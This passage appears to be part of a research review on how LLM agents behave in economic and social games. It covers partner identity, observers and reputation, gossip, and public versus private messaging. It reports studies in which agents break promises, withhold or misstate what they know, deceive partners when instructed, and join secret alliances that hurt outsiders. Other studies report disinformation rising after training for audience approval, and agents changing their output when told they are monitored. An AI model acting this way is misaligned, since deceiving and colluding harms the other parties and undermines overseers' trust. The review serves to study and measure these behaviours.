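With the first wording, the name made agents with a collective goal less generous and agents with a selfish goal more generous. Most of this effect disappeared with the second wording. But that version also left out the request for reasons and the reminder of the partner's name in every round, so the wording may not have caused the change. The reminders may have affected Claude, which in one game complained of "the SEVENTH reminder" about the rules and its partner.

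The prompt named the partner's model but not the agent's own, so an agent that didn't already know which model it was would have had no reason to think it was facing a copy of itself. Giving some partners a different model's name would show whether agents responded to their own name or to any name. When four copies of Sonnet 4 actually played together with a collective goal, the name raised contributions by up to 2.5 points, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

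### Human partners

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, had six models make offers to a human or an AI, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human. The table shows how much the offer changed, in percentage points of the sum, when the responder was human instead of AI.

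| Model | Playing for itself | Advising a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | +20.0 | +36.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.5 | −39.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | +10.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32.5 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −21.7 | +14.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +15.0 | +0.6 |

Averaged over the two settings, four models offered humans more and Gemma offered them much less. The larger Llama showed no clear difference on average because its effects in the two settings were large but in opposite directions. A study should therefore specify whom the agent represents as well as whom it faces.

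Larger offers to humans may reflect an expectation that people will reject unfair ones, as they are known to do in experiments. Taking away the responder's right to refuse would remove this reason for generosity.

A guessing game can measure expectations more directly. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. An agent that expects an average of 50 should guess about 33, but one that expects everyone to reason through every step should guess 0. The prompts differed only in whether the opponents were humans or other AI models. The players have nothing to share, so a difference between the guesses reflects what the agent expects of each kind of opponent. The study concludes that the models treat humans as less rational than themselves.

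Agents might also favour other agents over humans as a group. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, placed 64 agents in an allocation task based on Tajfel's. When all members of both groups were agents, they favoured their own group. The favouritism disappeared when the prompt stated that everyone in the other group was human, and allocations moved back towards an even split. It returned when agents doubted that the people were real.

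The researchers suggest that models have learned a norm of fairness to humans, which applies only when they believe a human is present. An agent that mistakes a person for another agent may treat that person as it would any outsider, but the results don't show that agents are biased against people they recognise as human. For designers, this means that the word "human" in a prompt may not be enough. The agent should also report whether it believes its partner is human, ideally in a separate call after the decision, so that the question can't influence the decision.

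### Partners the agent will meet again

Repetition gives players much less reason to cooperate if their partners change every round. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners.

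Most of the models' cooperation rates hardly changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, Gemma 7B fell only from 93% to 88%, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-mini cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi-mini's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

These results don't show that language models ignore whether they will meet a partner again. The prompt described each agent as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies" and allowed only a one-letter answer, which left no room to reason about future rounds. More capable models do seem to cooperate much less in repeated games when their partners change.

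The two conditions also differed in what the agents could remember. With a fixed partner, both agents could see the history. In the other condition, the agent could not see its opponent's past choices, and the opponent had no memory at all. An agent could therefore have responded to the statement about partners, to the missing history or to the opponent's different behaviour. To separate these effects, a designer could use a scripted opponent and show every agent the same past moves. The prompt would attribute the moves either to the current partner or to previous ones, and state whether the next round will be with the same partner.

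### Relatives and friends

There is much less evidence on personal ties, and some of it concerns moral judgements rather than interactions between agents. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone. Replacing the stranger in each dilemma with a relative or another close person made the models slightly more willing, on average, to break the rule.

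The models responded less to these ties than to descriptions of suffering or explicit statements of the benefits. Among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas, the ties had the largest effect of the three, raising support for breaking the rule by 12.2 percentage points. Models that stand in for people may therefore underestimate the effect of a family tie.

These judgements don't show how an agent would treat a relative in a game. The model chooses for a character in a story, and no partner responds. It also chooses between a rule and a person's welfare, whereas to cooperate in a social dilemma it would have to give up some of its own payoff. A model might approve of smuggling medicine for a sister and still defect against an agent described as its sister.

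In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues studied kinship among interacting GPT-4o-mini agents. The agents moved around a grid, gathered sugar, reproduced and could attack their neighbours. Each had a "gene", a number from −1 to 1 that its offspring inherited with small changes. According to the prompt, agents were more aggressive towards each other the more their genes differed.

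The difference between two agents' genes explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether they attacked. The effect may have been larger than this suggests, because attacks were rare, and even doubling the rate of a rare event explains little of the overall variation. Among agents that could see at least six others, the attack rate was 6.0% when the average genetic difference was below 0.3 and 12.3% when it was above 1.2. The second rate comes from only 219 decisions, though, and some of the highest attack rates were between agents whose genes were both close to −1, which doesn't fit a kinship effect. The negative number itself may have influenced the model.

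The agents also never learned that a neighbour was their parent or child. The experiment tested whether they would follow an instruction about numbers, which is poor evidence of how an agent would act if told that its partner was its daughter.

The evidence for friendship is even weaker, because Lorè and Heydari's friendship story also changed the agents' goal. A clean test would change only one sentence, such as "The other player is a close friend" or "You have never met the other player."

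Even that sentence could affect more than the relationship. An agent may assume that it will meet a friend again, or that a friend is more likely to cooperate. The designer can vary the first assumption by stating in half the runs of each condition that the players will never have further contact. To rule out the second, the designer could show the agent its partner's move before the agent chooses its own. In the standard game, an agent gives up 2 points by cooperating with a partner that has already cooperated. If it does this more often for a friend, its expectations about the friend's move can't explain the difference.

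## Adding an audience

An agent's choice can also depend on who else will see it. Studies use the word "audience" for at least four kinds of observer, and each gives the agent a different reason to change its behaviour.

| Audience | What it does with what it sees | What the agent can gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator | Judges the agent by some standard | A good assessment |
| Passive listener | Nothing | Nothing, apart from being understood |
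| Future partners | Decide how to treat the agent | Better treatment later, which may repay a cost now |
| Public | Chooses between the agent and its rivals | Sales, votes or followers |

Of the four, only future partners reliably make cooperation pay. An evaluator encourages cooperation if the agent expects it to value cooperation, but one that grades negotiating skill may encourage the opposite. A public rewards whatever it likes, including false claims that it can't check. (Hiding a manager's punishments, as Seyedin and colleagues did, is a different manipulation, because it changes what the agents see and not who sees them.)

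### Debates under observation

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo compared evaluators with a passive listener. In each debate, four GPT-5.2 agents argued for ten rounds about whether AI is conscious. The researchers ran 20 debates with each of five notices, 100 in all. Their main measure was the rise in vocabulary diversity (the number of different words divided by the total number) from the first round to the last.

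| Notice to the agents | Rise in vocabulary diversity | Average message length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| The same, without naming the observer | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI auditing system is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

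Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that agents adapt their style to the observer, and that human evaluators have a stronger effect than automated ones. The evidence for this is weak. In vocabulary, only the first row and the last differed by a statistically significant amount. Agents monitored by researchers differed from unmonitored agents by 4.3 points, and human and AI monitoring differed by at most 2.7, so both differences could be due to chance. Diversity also rose more with no observer than with a passive audience, which wouldn't happen if simply being seen increased it. The effect on message length is statistically much clearer, but messages written for an audience were only about 3% longer than the others.

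The measure of vocabulary diversity is itself a problem because it depends on the length of the text. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. Adding "and the cat saw the dog" lowers the ratio to 5/11, or 0.45. If agents write shorter messages towards the end of a debate, their vocabulary will seem to become more diverse. The lengths in the table are averages over whole debates, so they don't show whether this happened. Comparing samples of equal length from the first and last rounds would avoid the problem.

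The paper also gives two incompatible descriptions of the fifth notice. The methods section says it is the AI-auditor notice listed in the table, but an earlier section says it is a rewording of the notice that nobody is monitoring. If the earlier description is right, the study contains no evidence about AI auditors, and the difference between 22.2% and 20.6% shows how much results vary between two notices with the same meaning.

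Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that a second run of the other four conditions gave almost identical results. In three of the four, the averages from the two runs matched to a tenth of a percentage point. With 20 debates per run and the variation they report, the averages of independent runs would typically differ by one or two points, so it is doubtful that these runs were independent.

Two features of the design would limit the conclusions even with a better measure. Every condition included a notice, so the study can't show whether telling agents they were monitored raised diversity or telling them they weren't lowered it. The monitoring notices also said that the evaluation covered how agents represented their own nature, which is a strong hint about what to say in a debate on AI consciousness.

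More importantly for research on cooperation, no agent had to give anything up to use more varied words, so these debates don't show whether an observed agent would contribute more to a shared pool.

### Choices that go on a record

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of being observed when cooperating did lower the agent's own payoff. Each trial was a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent usually saw the stranger's recent moves and public score, which ranged from −5 to 5, rising by 1 each time the stranger cooperated and falling by 1 each time it defected.

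The main set had 1,000 trials. In half of them, the prompt stated that future opponents would see the agent's choice, and that cooperating would raise its own score by 1 while defecting would lower it by 1. In the other half, the prompt stated that the choice was anonymous. The observability effect is the difference between the two cooperation rates:

observability effect = cooperation rate in public − cooperation rate in private.

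Three reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often in public, while two ordinary instruction-tuned models cooperated 3.9 points more often. With this number of trials, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points, so only the increase for the reasoning models is clear. All five were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and much larger models may respond differently.

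The stranger's reputation affected cooperation far more than the agent's own. Reasoning models cooperated 53.2 points more often with strangers who had high scores (3 to 5) than with those who had low ones (−5 to −3). For the instruction-tuned models, the difference was 37.2 points. This imbalance may be reasonable, because each trial ended after one round and no later opponent saw the result, so the agent's own score had no real value. The experiment therefore measured how agents responded to a statement about future partners, not whether they had learned that a good reputation is beneficial.

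The way the prompt expressed reputation may also have caused some of the effect. If an agent treated reputation points as ordinary points, its payoffs in the public condition would be:

| | Stranger cooperates | Stranger defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Agent defects | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Cooperating would then earn at least as much as defecting in the first column and more in the second. An agent could therefore cooperate just by adding up the numbers, without considering future partners. To rule this out, a designer could record the choice in words, or add a condition in which the agent gains or loses the same reputation points but nobody will ever see them.

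### Why reputation did less than repeated play

A good reputation is valuable when an agent will go on to play new partners who can see it. Tewolde and colleagues compared this arrangement with repeated play against the same partner. In their reputation condition, agents met new partners every round and saw how those partners had acted in their last three rounds. A fuller version of the record also showed how those partners' earlier partners had acted.

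The agents played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and can gain by undercutting each other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. The table rescales the agents' average earnings so that 0 is what they get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

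| Game | One round | Same partner | New partners, simple record | New partners, fuller record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Reputation helped in three of the games, but always less than keeping the same partner did. It didn't help in the traveller's dilemma.

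One possible explanation is that a good record did little to win cooperation, which gave agents less reason to build one. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, so a bad record did hurt. But they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. Partners lack a record only in the first round, however, so agents may have cooperated less later because they had met defectors by then, whatever their current partner's record.

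The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. In the reputation conditions, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of decisions. They occasionally mentioned returning a favour or punishing a defection in repeated play, but not when partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues add that changing partners makes free-riding easier to get away with, and that a few defectors can spoil many interactions because they keep meeting new partners.

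It is more surprising that the fuller record did worse than the simple one, because only the fuller record can distinguish an agent that defects out of greed from one that defects to punish a defector. The extra text may have been hard for the models to use. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents also earned more when the record covered two rounds instead of three. A designer who wants reputations to matter should therefore start with a short record and check that agents can correctly answer questions about it.

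### Gossip

In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the harness supplied an accurate record. Agents can also learn about one another from gossip, which may be vague or false. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied this with a donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. After each round, the donor and recipient switch roles and get new partners. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can't return a donation directly to its donor.

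Zhu and colleagues worked out when self-interested agents could still cooperate:

- If only the donor and recipient know what the donor did, helping never pays, because no later partner can reward it.
- If everyone learns what the donor did, agents can agree to help only those who have never refused to help. A donor then pays *c* now to receive *b* in the next round. If the game continues with probability *p*, helping is worthwhile when *pb* is at least *c*, so *p* must be at least *c*/*b*.
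- If the agents know which round is the last, cooperation unravels backwards from that round, as in other repeated games, even when everyone sees everything.

For example, if helping costs 1 and being helped is worth 4, the game needs at least a 25% chance of continuing. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, so the threshold is 50%. Their game had an 80% chance of continuing, so a lack of incentive doesn't explain the weak effect of reputation.

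In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the recipient broadcast a message about the donor to all the other agents, in one of five tones to show how strongly it approved or disapproved. Across eight models, agents cooperated more when they could gossip. They gradually stopped helping persistent defectors, and they could discount some false gossip by comparing it with their own experience. A bare label of good or bad didn't fully replace the messages, which suggests that the wording helped agents agree on what counted as acceptable behaviour.

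The researchers also conclude that reasoning models cooperate when reputation makes it worthwhile, whereas chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't. Not every chat model did so, however. Without gossip, GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that this cooperation relies on social reasoning the models already acquired in training. The experiment therefore shows what gossip adds for agents that know what a reputation is, but not whether agents would discover its value by themselves. Related evidence comes from *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), which found that how far gossip travels affects how much agents cooperate when they aren't language models and learn only from rewards.

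### Training on a public's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a public whose approval is the prize. They trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For sales, the training worked like this:

1. The model wrote two pitches for the same product from its description.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, each chose the product they would buy. Each customer had a short biography, and at least some were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
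3. The researchers trained the model to produce pitches like the one the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

El and Zou report that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

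The gains are head-to-head results, so a 6.3% gain in sales means customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.3% of the time. The increases in bad behaviour are relative, and some start from very low rates. The sales figures come from two training methods, and the election figures from two models. The 6.3% gain in sales came from a Llama model whose deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%.

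The figures in the next table come from one model per task, each trained with the second method. The last two columns show the percentage of texts in which GPT-4o found the problem.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Problem | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Adds figures not in the source | 5.08% | 6.41% |
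| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Uses populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Adds figures not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Encourages unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% |

The increase in invented figures on social media is large and clear. In one post, the model changed a death toll of at least 78 to 80. The increase in deceptive sales pitches is much less certain, because it is only about 3 in 1,000. When GPT-4o graded the untrained model's pitches three times, its estimates of the deceptive share ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a spread of about 8 in 1,000. Training did not always make a model less truthful. Llama's social media posts became more popular while the share with invented figures fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

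El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers, voters and followers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still increased on average. But the average change in election disinformation was about zero, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly, so the side effects of seeking approval depend partly on the audience.

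Llama's sales pitches became more popular with people as well as with simulated customers. When 38 people compared pitches from before and after training, they preferred the later version in 56.2% of 925 choices.

These are effects of training, and they don't show that a model becomes dishonest when it knows people are watching. The model was writing to win over an audience both before and after training changed its weights, with the same kind of prompt and instructions to stay faithful to the source. Training reinforces whatever features the winning texts share, so these effects don't require the model to consider its audience. If customers prefer pitches that mention a soft silicone case, the model will mention silicone more often, even for products whose descriptions don't.

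The experiment also lacks a control for the effect of training itself. A model might become less faithful to its sources after training on any selection of its own texts. El and Zou could test this by training another copy on randomly chosen pitches. If that copy invented as many details, the customers' preferences wouldn't be the cause.

### Comparing audiences in one experiment

No study described here tests all four audiences on the same choice between cooperating and getting a higher payoff. A researcher could do this with a prisoner's dilemma by adding one sentence to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

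| Condition | Sentence added |
| --- | --- |
| No notice | None |
| Passive listener | "An observer will see your choice but cannot respond or tell anyone." |
| Evaluator | "A reviewer will see your choice and grade it." |
| Future partners | "Your next partners will see your choice before they decide how to treat you." |
| Public | "Ten observers will see both choices, and each will award a point to one player." |

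The condition without a notice is essential, because even telling the agent it is not being monitored brings up the subject. In the last two conditions, the harness should implement what the prompt describes, so future partners should actually see the record and the observers' points should count towards the agent's earnings.

The evaluator condition needs two more versions, one where the reviewer grades fairness and one where it grades points earned. If agents cooperate more when graded on fairness and less when graded on points, they are following the standard in the prompt. If they cooperate more in both versions than when no reviewer is mentioned, being observed has an effect of its own.

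## Letting agents talk in public and in private

The observers in the last section saw an agent's choice but took no part in the game. Agents can also talk to one another. In most experiments they can promise anything, because sending a message doesn't itself change their payoffs and the harness doesn't enforce promises. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Whether cheap talk can help depends on the game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more, so hearing a promise to cooperate gives an agent no reason to cooperate too. In a stag hunt, the best choice is to match the partner's choice. Suppose mutual cooperation earns 4 each, mutual defection earns 2 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating earns 4*q* on average and defecting earns 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. Cooperating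 is therefore better when *q* is above two thirds, and a believable message can raise *q* past that point. But the message doesn't prove that the partner will cooperate, because a partner that plans to defect also benefits if the agent cooperates, getting 3 instead of 2.

Messages can have at least four effects, and each needs its own measure.

| Effect | Example | How to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
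| Coordinating expectations | Two agents agree to cooperate in a stag hunt | Whether agents predict each other's choices better with messages than without |
| Creating a norm | An agent proposes that nobody attack without warning | Whether agents that didn't propose the rule follow it |
| Misleading | An agent promises 20 tokens and gives none | Compare statements with actions, and public messages with private ones |
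| Forming an alliance | Two of four players protect each other | What outsiders earn with and without the private channel |

### Promises in six games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, from April 2026, compared promises with actions in six one-shot games. In three of them, agents make a yes-or-no choice about whether to volunteer for a job that somebody has to do, order an expensive dish when the table splits the bill, or go to a bar that is pleasant only when less than half the group goes. In the other three, they choose a number from 0 to 5, which is their catch of fish from a shared lake, their contribution to a pool, or their effort on a project whose reward depends on whoever works least.

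The agents didn't write their own promises. The researchers told each agent in the prompt what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice, so all nine models had the same opportunities to break a promise. They sorted the broken promises by the effect each would have had if everyone else had kept their word. The last column averages the paper's results over models, games and group sizes.

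| Class | Agent's payoff | Group's outcome | How often agents did this when they could | Share of all scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% | 29% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% | 16% |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% | 3% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% | 9% |

Agents broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, but the breach benefited the agent at the group's expense in only about 16%. In one fishing scenario, three agents share a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total. Two have announced 4 fish each and the third 2, so if they all keep their promises, they catch 10 and nobody earns anything. If the third agent catches 1 fish instead, the lake survives and all three keep their catch, but the study still counts the broken promise as a lie.

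The table below gives the results by model. The last column is the share of broken promises that the model's explanation never mentioned.

| Model | Promises broken, all games | Promises broken, public goods | Promise never mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 37% | 42% |
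| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 46% | 26% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.6% | 83% | 19% |
| GPT-5 nano | 55.5% | 50% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0% | 29% | 47% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% | 0% | 59% |

The assigned promises ranged evenly from 0 to 5 tokens, so an agent that always gives nothing breaks five out of six, which explains the 83% figure for public goods. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 235B seem to have given nothing every time. They would have scored the same without reading the promise, so the result shows that the promise had no influence on them, not that they tend to deceive. A promise they had made themselves might have influenced them more. A designer can measure this influence by comparing what an agent gives after promising 5 tokens, after promising none and after making no promise.

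To find out whether the models recognised that they were breaking promises, the researchers had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations for 20,428 broken promises. About half never mentioned the promise. The researchers conclude that most of the models break promises without verbalised awareness. Their data support this only if neutral remarks about changing course are treated as a lack of awareness. Otherwise it is true of four of the nine models (GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek).

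Even for those four, the evidence is limited. The agents were told to give only brief reasoning, and one that doesn't mention the promise may still have considered it. Some breaches may also be recording errors. In one of the paper's examples, the agent explains why it should keep its promise to catch no fish, but the recorded catch is 5.

No player in these games could punish a liar afterwards. *When Agents Lie* (2026) studies lying in repeated games, where a player who breaks a promise can be worse off later.

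### Public comments and private notes in a market

Comparing an agent's public and private messages can reveal what it chose not to share. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) made this comparison in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. Each of three traders knew one or two of the three facts that together determined the answer. They took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds. On each turn, a trader wrote a private justification that only it would see again, and in half the set-ups it could also post a public comment.

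Allowing comments had no clear effect on how close the final price came to the truth, even though the answer would have been obvious if all three traders had posted what they knew. Private messages averaged 83.5 words and public ones 40.

Galanis calls this gap information hoarding. Length is a weak measure of hoarding, because agents had to justify a trade in the private text but not in the public comment. It would be better to list the facts in each private text and count how many appear in the public comment. Galanis's other measure is closer to this. It uses Gemini 3 Flash to classify each comment as revealing the trader's information, withholding it or stating the opposite. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the traders.

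In a second wave of markets, the prompt also described the results of the first wave. The word gap grew by 14.8 words, and the odds of a comment falling into a more deceptive category rose about 2.4 times. One of those results was that public comments had not affected accuracy, so agents may have seen less reason to share what they knew. The two waves also ran one after the other instead of being randomly mixed, although they used the same model versions. Testing each disclosed finding separately would show which one made agents more secretive.

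The timing of honest comments suggests that agents weren't planning their concealment carefully. A trader loses nothing by revealing a fact after its last trade, but the first two traders were hardly more open on their last turns. Comments were more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where rounds 3 and 6 came well before the end. The third trader always acted in those rounds, so the pattern could come from that trader's place in the turn order or from a habit of treating those round numbers as endings.

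### Honest and deceptive agents with the same channel

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) found that messages helped honest agents cooperate and helped deceptive agents exploit others. All the agents ran on Gemma 3 12B. A neutral agent tried to maximise its payoff, a benevolent one was told not to exploit others, and a deceptive one was told to mislead others for its own benefit.

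In the first experiment, pairs played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The harness reversed each choice with 10% probability, so an agent that saw a defection couldn't be sure its partner had meant it. Messages helped neutral agents recover from these accidents. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% of the time without.

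Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none and deceptive agents broke 84%. The researchers also measured how much a message reduced uncertainty about the sender's next action, where 1 bit would remove all uncertainty about an evenly balanced choice between two options. Messages reduced uncertainty by about 0.5 bits for neutral and benevolent agents and 0.02 for deceptive ones, which promised cooperation whatever they were about to do. This measures how informative messages are rather than how honest, so an agent that always did the opposite of what it promised would score as well as one that always kept its word.

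Deceptive agents earned slightly more than their neutral partners, at 1.69 points per round against 1.55, but two neutral agents playing together earned 2.33 each. Deceivers earned less than they could have by being honest because their partners stopped cooperating. In a simulated population where the types that earned more became more common, deceivers died out when messages were allowed.

The second experiment was a public goods game for four players. In each round, an agent either harvests apples, which the harvesters share equally, or cleans up pollution and earns nothing. Pollution rises by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so two agents have to clean in a typical round to keep the apples growing. The table shows average earnings per round when one deceptive agent joined three others.

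| Other three agents | Deceiver, no messages | Each of the others, no messages | Deceiver, messages | Each of the others, messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolent | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |

The groups earned more in total with messages than without, but the deceiver's earnings rose by more than the group's total, so the other agents together earned less. The deceiver had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, and the others cleaned more often than they did without messages.

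The researchers attribute the different outcomes to who is harmed by retaliation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can defect against the partner that lied to it. In the apple game, an agent that stops cleaning in protest reduces the harvest for everybody, including other cleaners, and nobody can stop the liar from harvesting. This is plausible, but the games also differ in group size and in whether messages are private or public. Letting the group vote to exclude a player from the harvest, with everything else unchanged, would test this explanation directly.

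The deceptive "disposition" was also an instruction to deceive, so the study doesn't show that messages bring out dishonesty in an agent with ordinary instructions. The pattern of honest agents benefiting from talk also doesn't hold for every model. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in four games and found that talking could raise or lower cooperation, depending on the model and game. In the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents with selfish personas cooperated 18% of the time when they could write to each other in English, and at least 88% of the time when their messages contained only numbers. GPT-4o agents cooperated more with English messages than with numbers when at least one agent was selfish.

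Buscemi and colleagues also ran a control in which the harness inserted random numbers in place of messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at the end of repeated games with the random numbers than with no messages, and often more than with real messages. Comparing only real messages with silence would have made this increase look like an effect of communication.

### Talk and war

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studies a game in which two agents choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. The best outcome for an agent is attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being attacked while doing nothing. The game ends after any attack or after ten periods, though the agents don't know this limit. In one condition, each agent could post messages that the other would see from the next period onwards. Each model played 20 games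 per condition against a copy of itself.

| Model | Games ending in war, no messages | Games ending in war, messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 42.5% |

Chupilkin concludes that communication reduced war by allowing agents to signal and reciprocate. Some agents did try to do this. For example, one GPT-5 agent proposed that either side announce an attack one period in advance, which could have become a norm.

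But the content of the messages can't explain the fall in the war rate, because almost all of the reduction came in the first period, before either agent had read anything from the other. That period accounted for 51 of the 52 wars without messages and 33 of the 34 with them. Agents may have held back because they expected to be able to talk later, or because the mention of a public channel made the game seem more cooperative. After the first period, war was rare in both conditions, so there were few wars for messages to prevent.

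Two further conditions would help separate these explanations. In one, agents would exchange messages before the first choice. In the other, the prompt would mention the channel, but the harness would deliver only blank messages. If war fell just as much with blank messages, the agents would be responding to the prompt rather than to each other.

### Secret alliances

A private channel can also help some agents while harming the rest. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games a secret advantage to share with one partner, either a private channel or strategic advice. They told the agents that this was unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted both kinds at least 98% of the time.

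Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused to join a secret alliance when the offer called it unfair. When the offer left out that language, they accepted between 49% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of advantage. Several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused offers described as unfair but accepted them under neutral wording. Raising ethical concerns in the offer cut acceptance among the larger models to between 0% and 16%. One refusal is therefore poor evidence that an agent won't join a secret alliance when the offer is worded differently.

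Acceptance didn't always produce an alliance, because the chosen partner also had to agree. When alliances formed, outsiders fell behind. On a scale where 1 means that all players earned the same, equality in a bluffing game fell from 0.74 to 0.60 with the private channel and to 0.69 with the advice. In a game of harvesting and cleaning, it fell from 0.94 to 0.67 with the private channel and to 0.79 with the advice. Only four small open-weight models played these games, so it is unknown how much harm alliances between stronger models might do.

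### Which channels to open

The research question should determine which channels the agents have. A study of promises needs a public channel, or a private one between two partners. A study of alliances needs private messages among at least three agents, so that there is an outsider. In every case, the designer should also run the same game in silence and with random or blank messages.

Public and private channels can be compared fairly only if an agent can reach the same number of others through each, which wasn't possible in the Hierarchical Game. Message order also matters, because an agent that always writes second can adapt its promise to the first agent's message. The harness should therefore collect messages simultaneously or alternate who writes first.

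Agents that can send each other only numbers may still communicate. In about a third of Buscemi and colleagues' one-shot tests, an agent's choice depended on the numbers its partner had sent, although nobody had given those numbers a meaning. Random numbers supplied by the test software never had a significant effect in those tests.

### What to log

The log should record each message, its time, its recipients and what the sender had seen when writing it. It should also record the action the agent chose separately from the action the harness carried out. Otherwise, a choice that the harness randomly reversed will look like a broken promise.

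Researchers can distinguish a lie from a change of mind by asking each agent for its plan in private before each message and again before it acts. An agent that promises 20 tokens while planning to give nothing has misrepresented its plan. If it plans to give 20 and promises 20, but gives nothing after reading that everyone else will free-ride, it has broken a promise but may not have lied. Asking for a plan could change agents' behaviour, so some runs should leave the question out.

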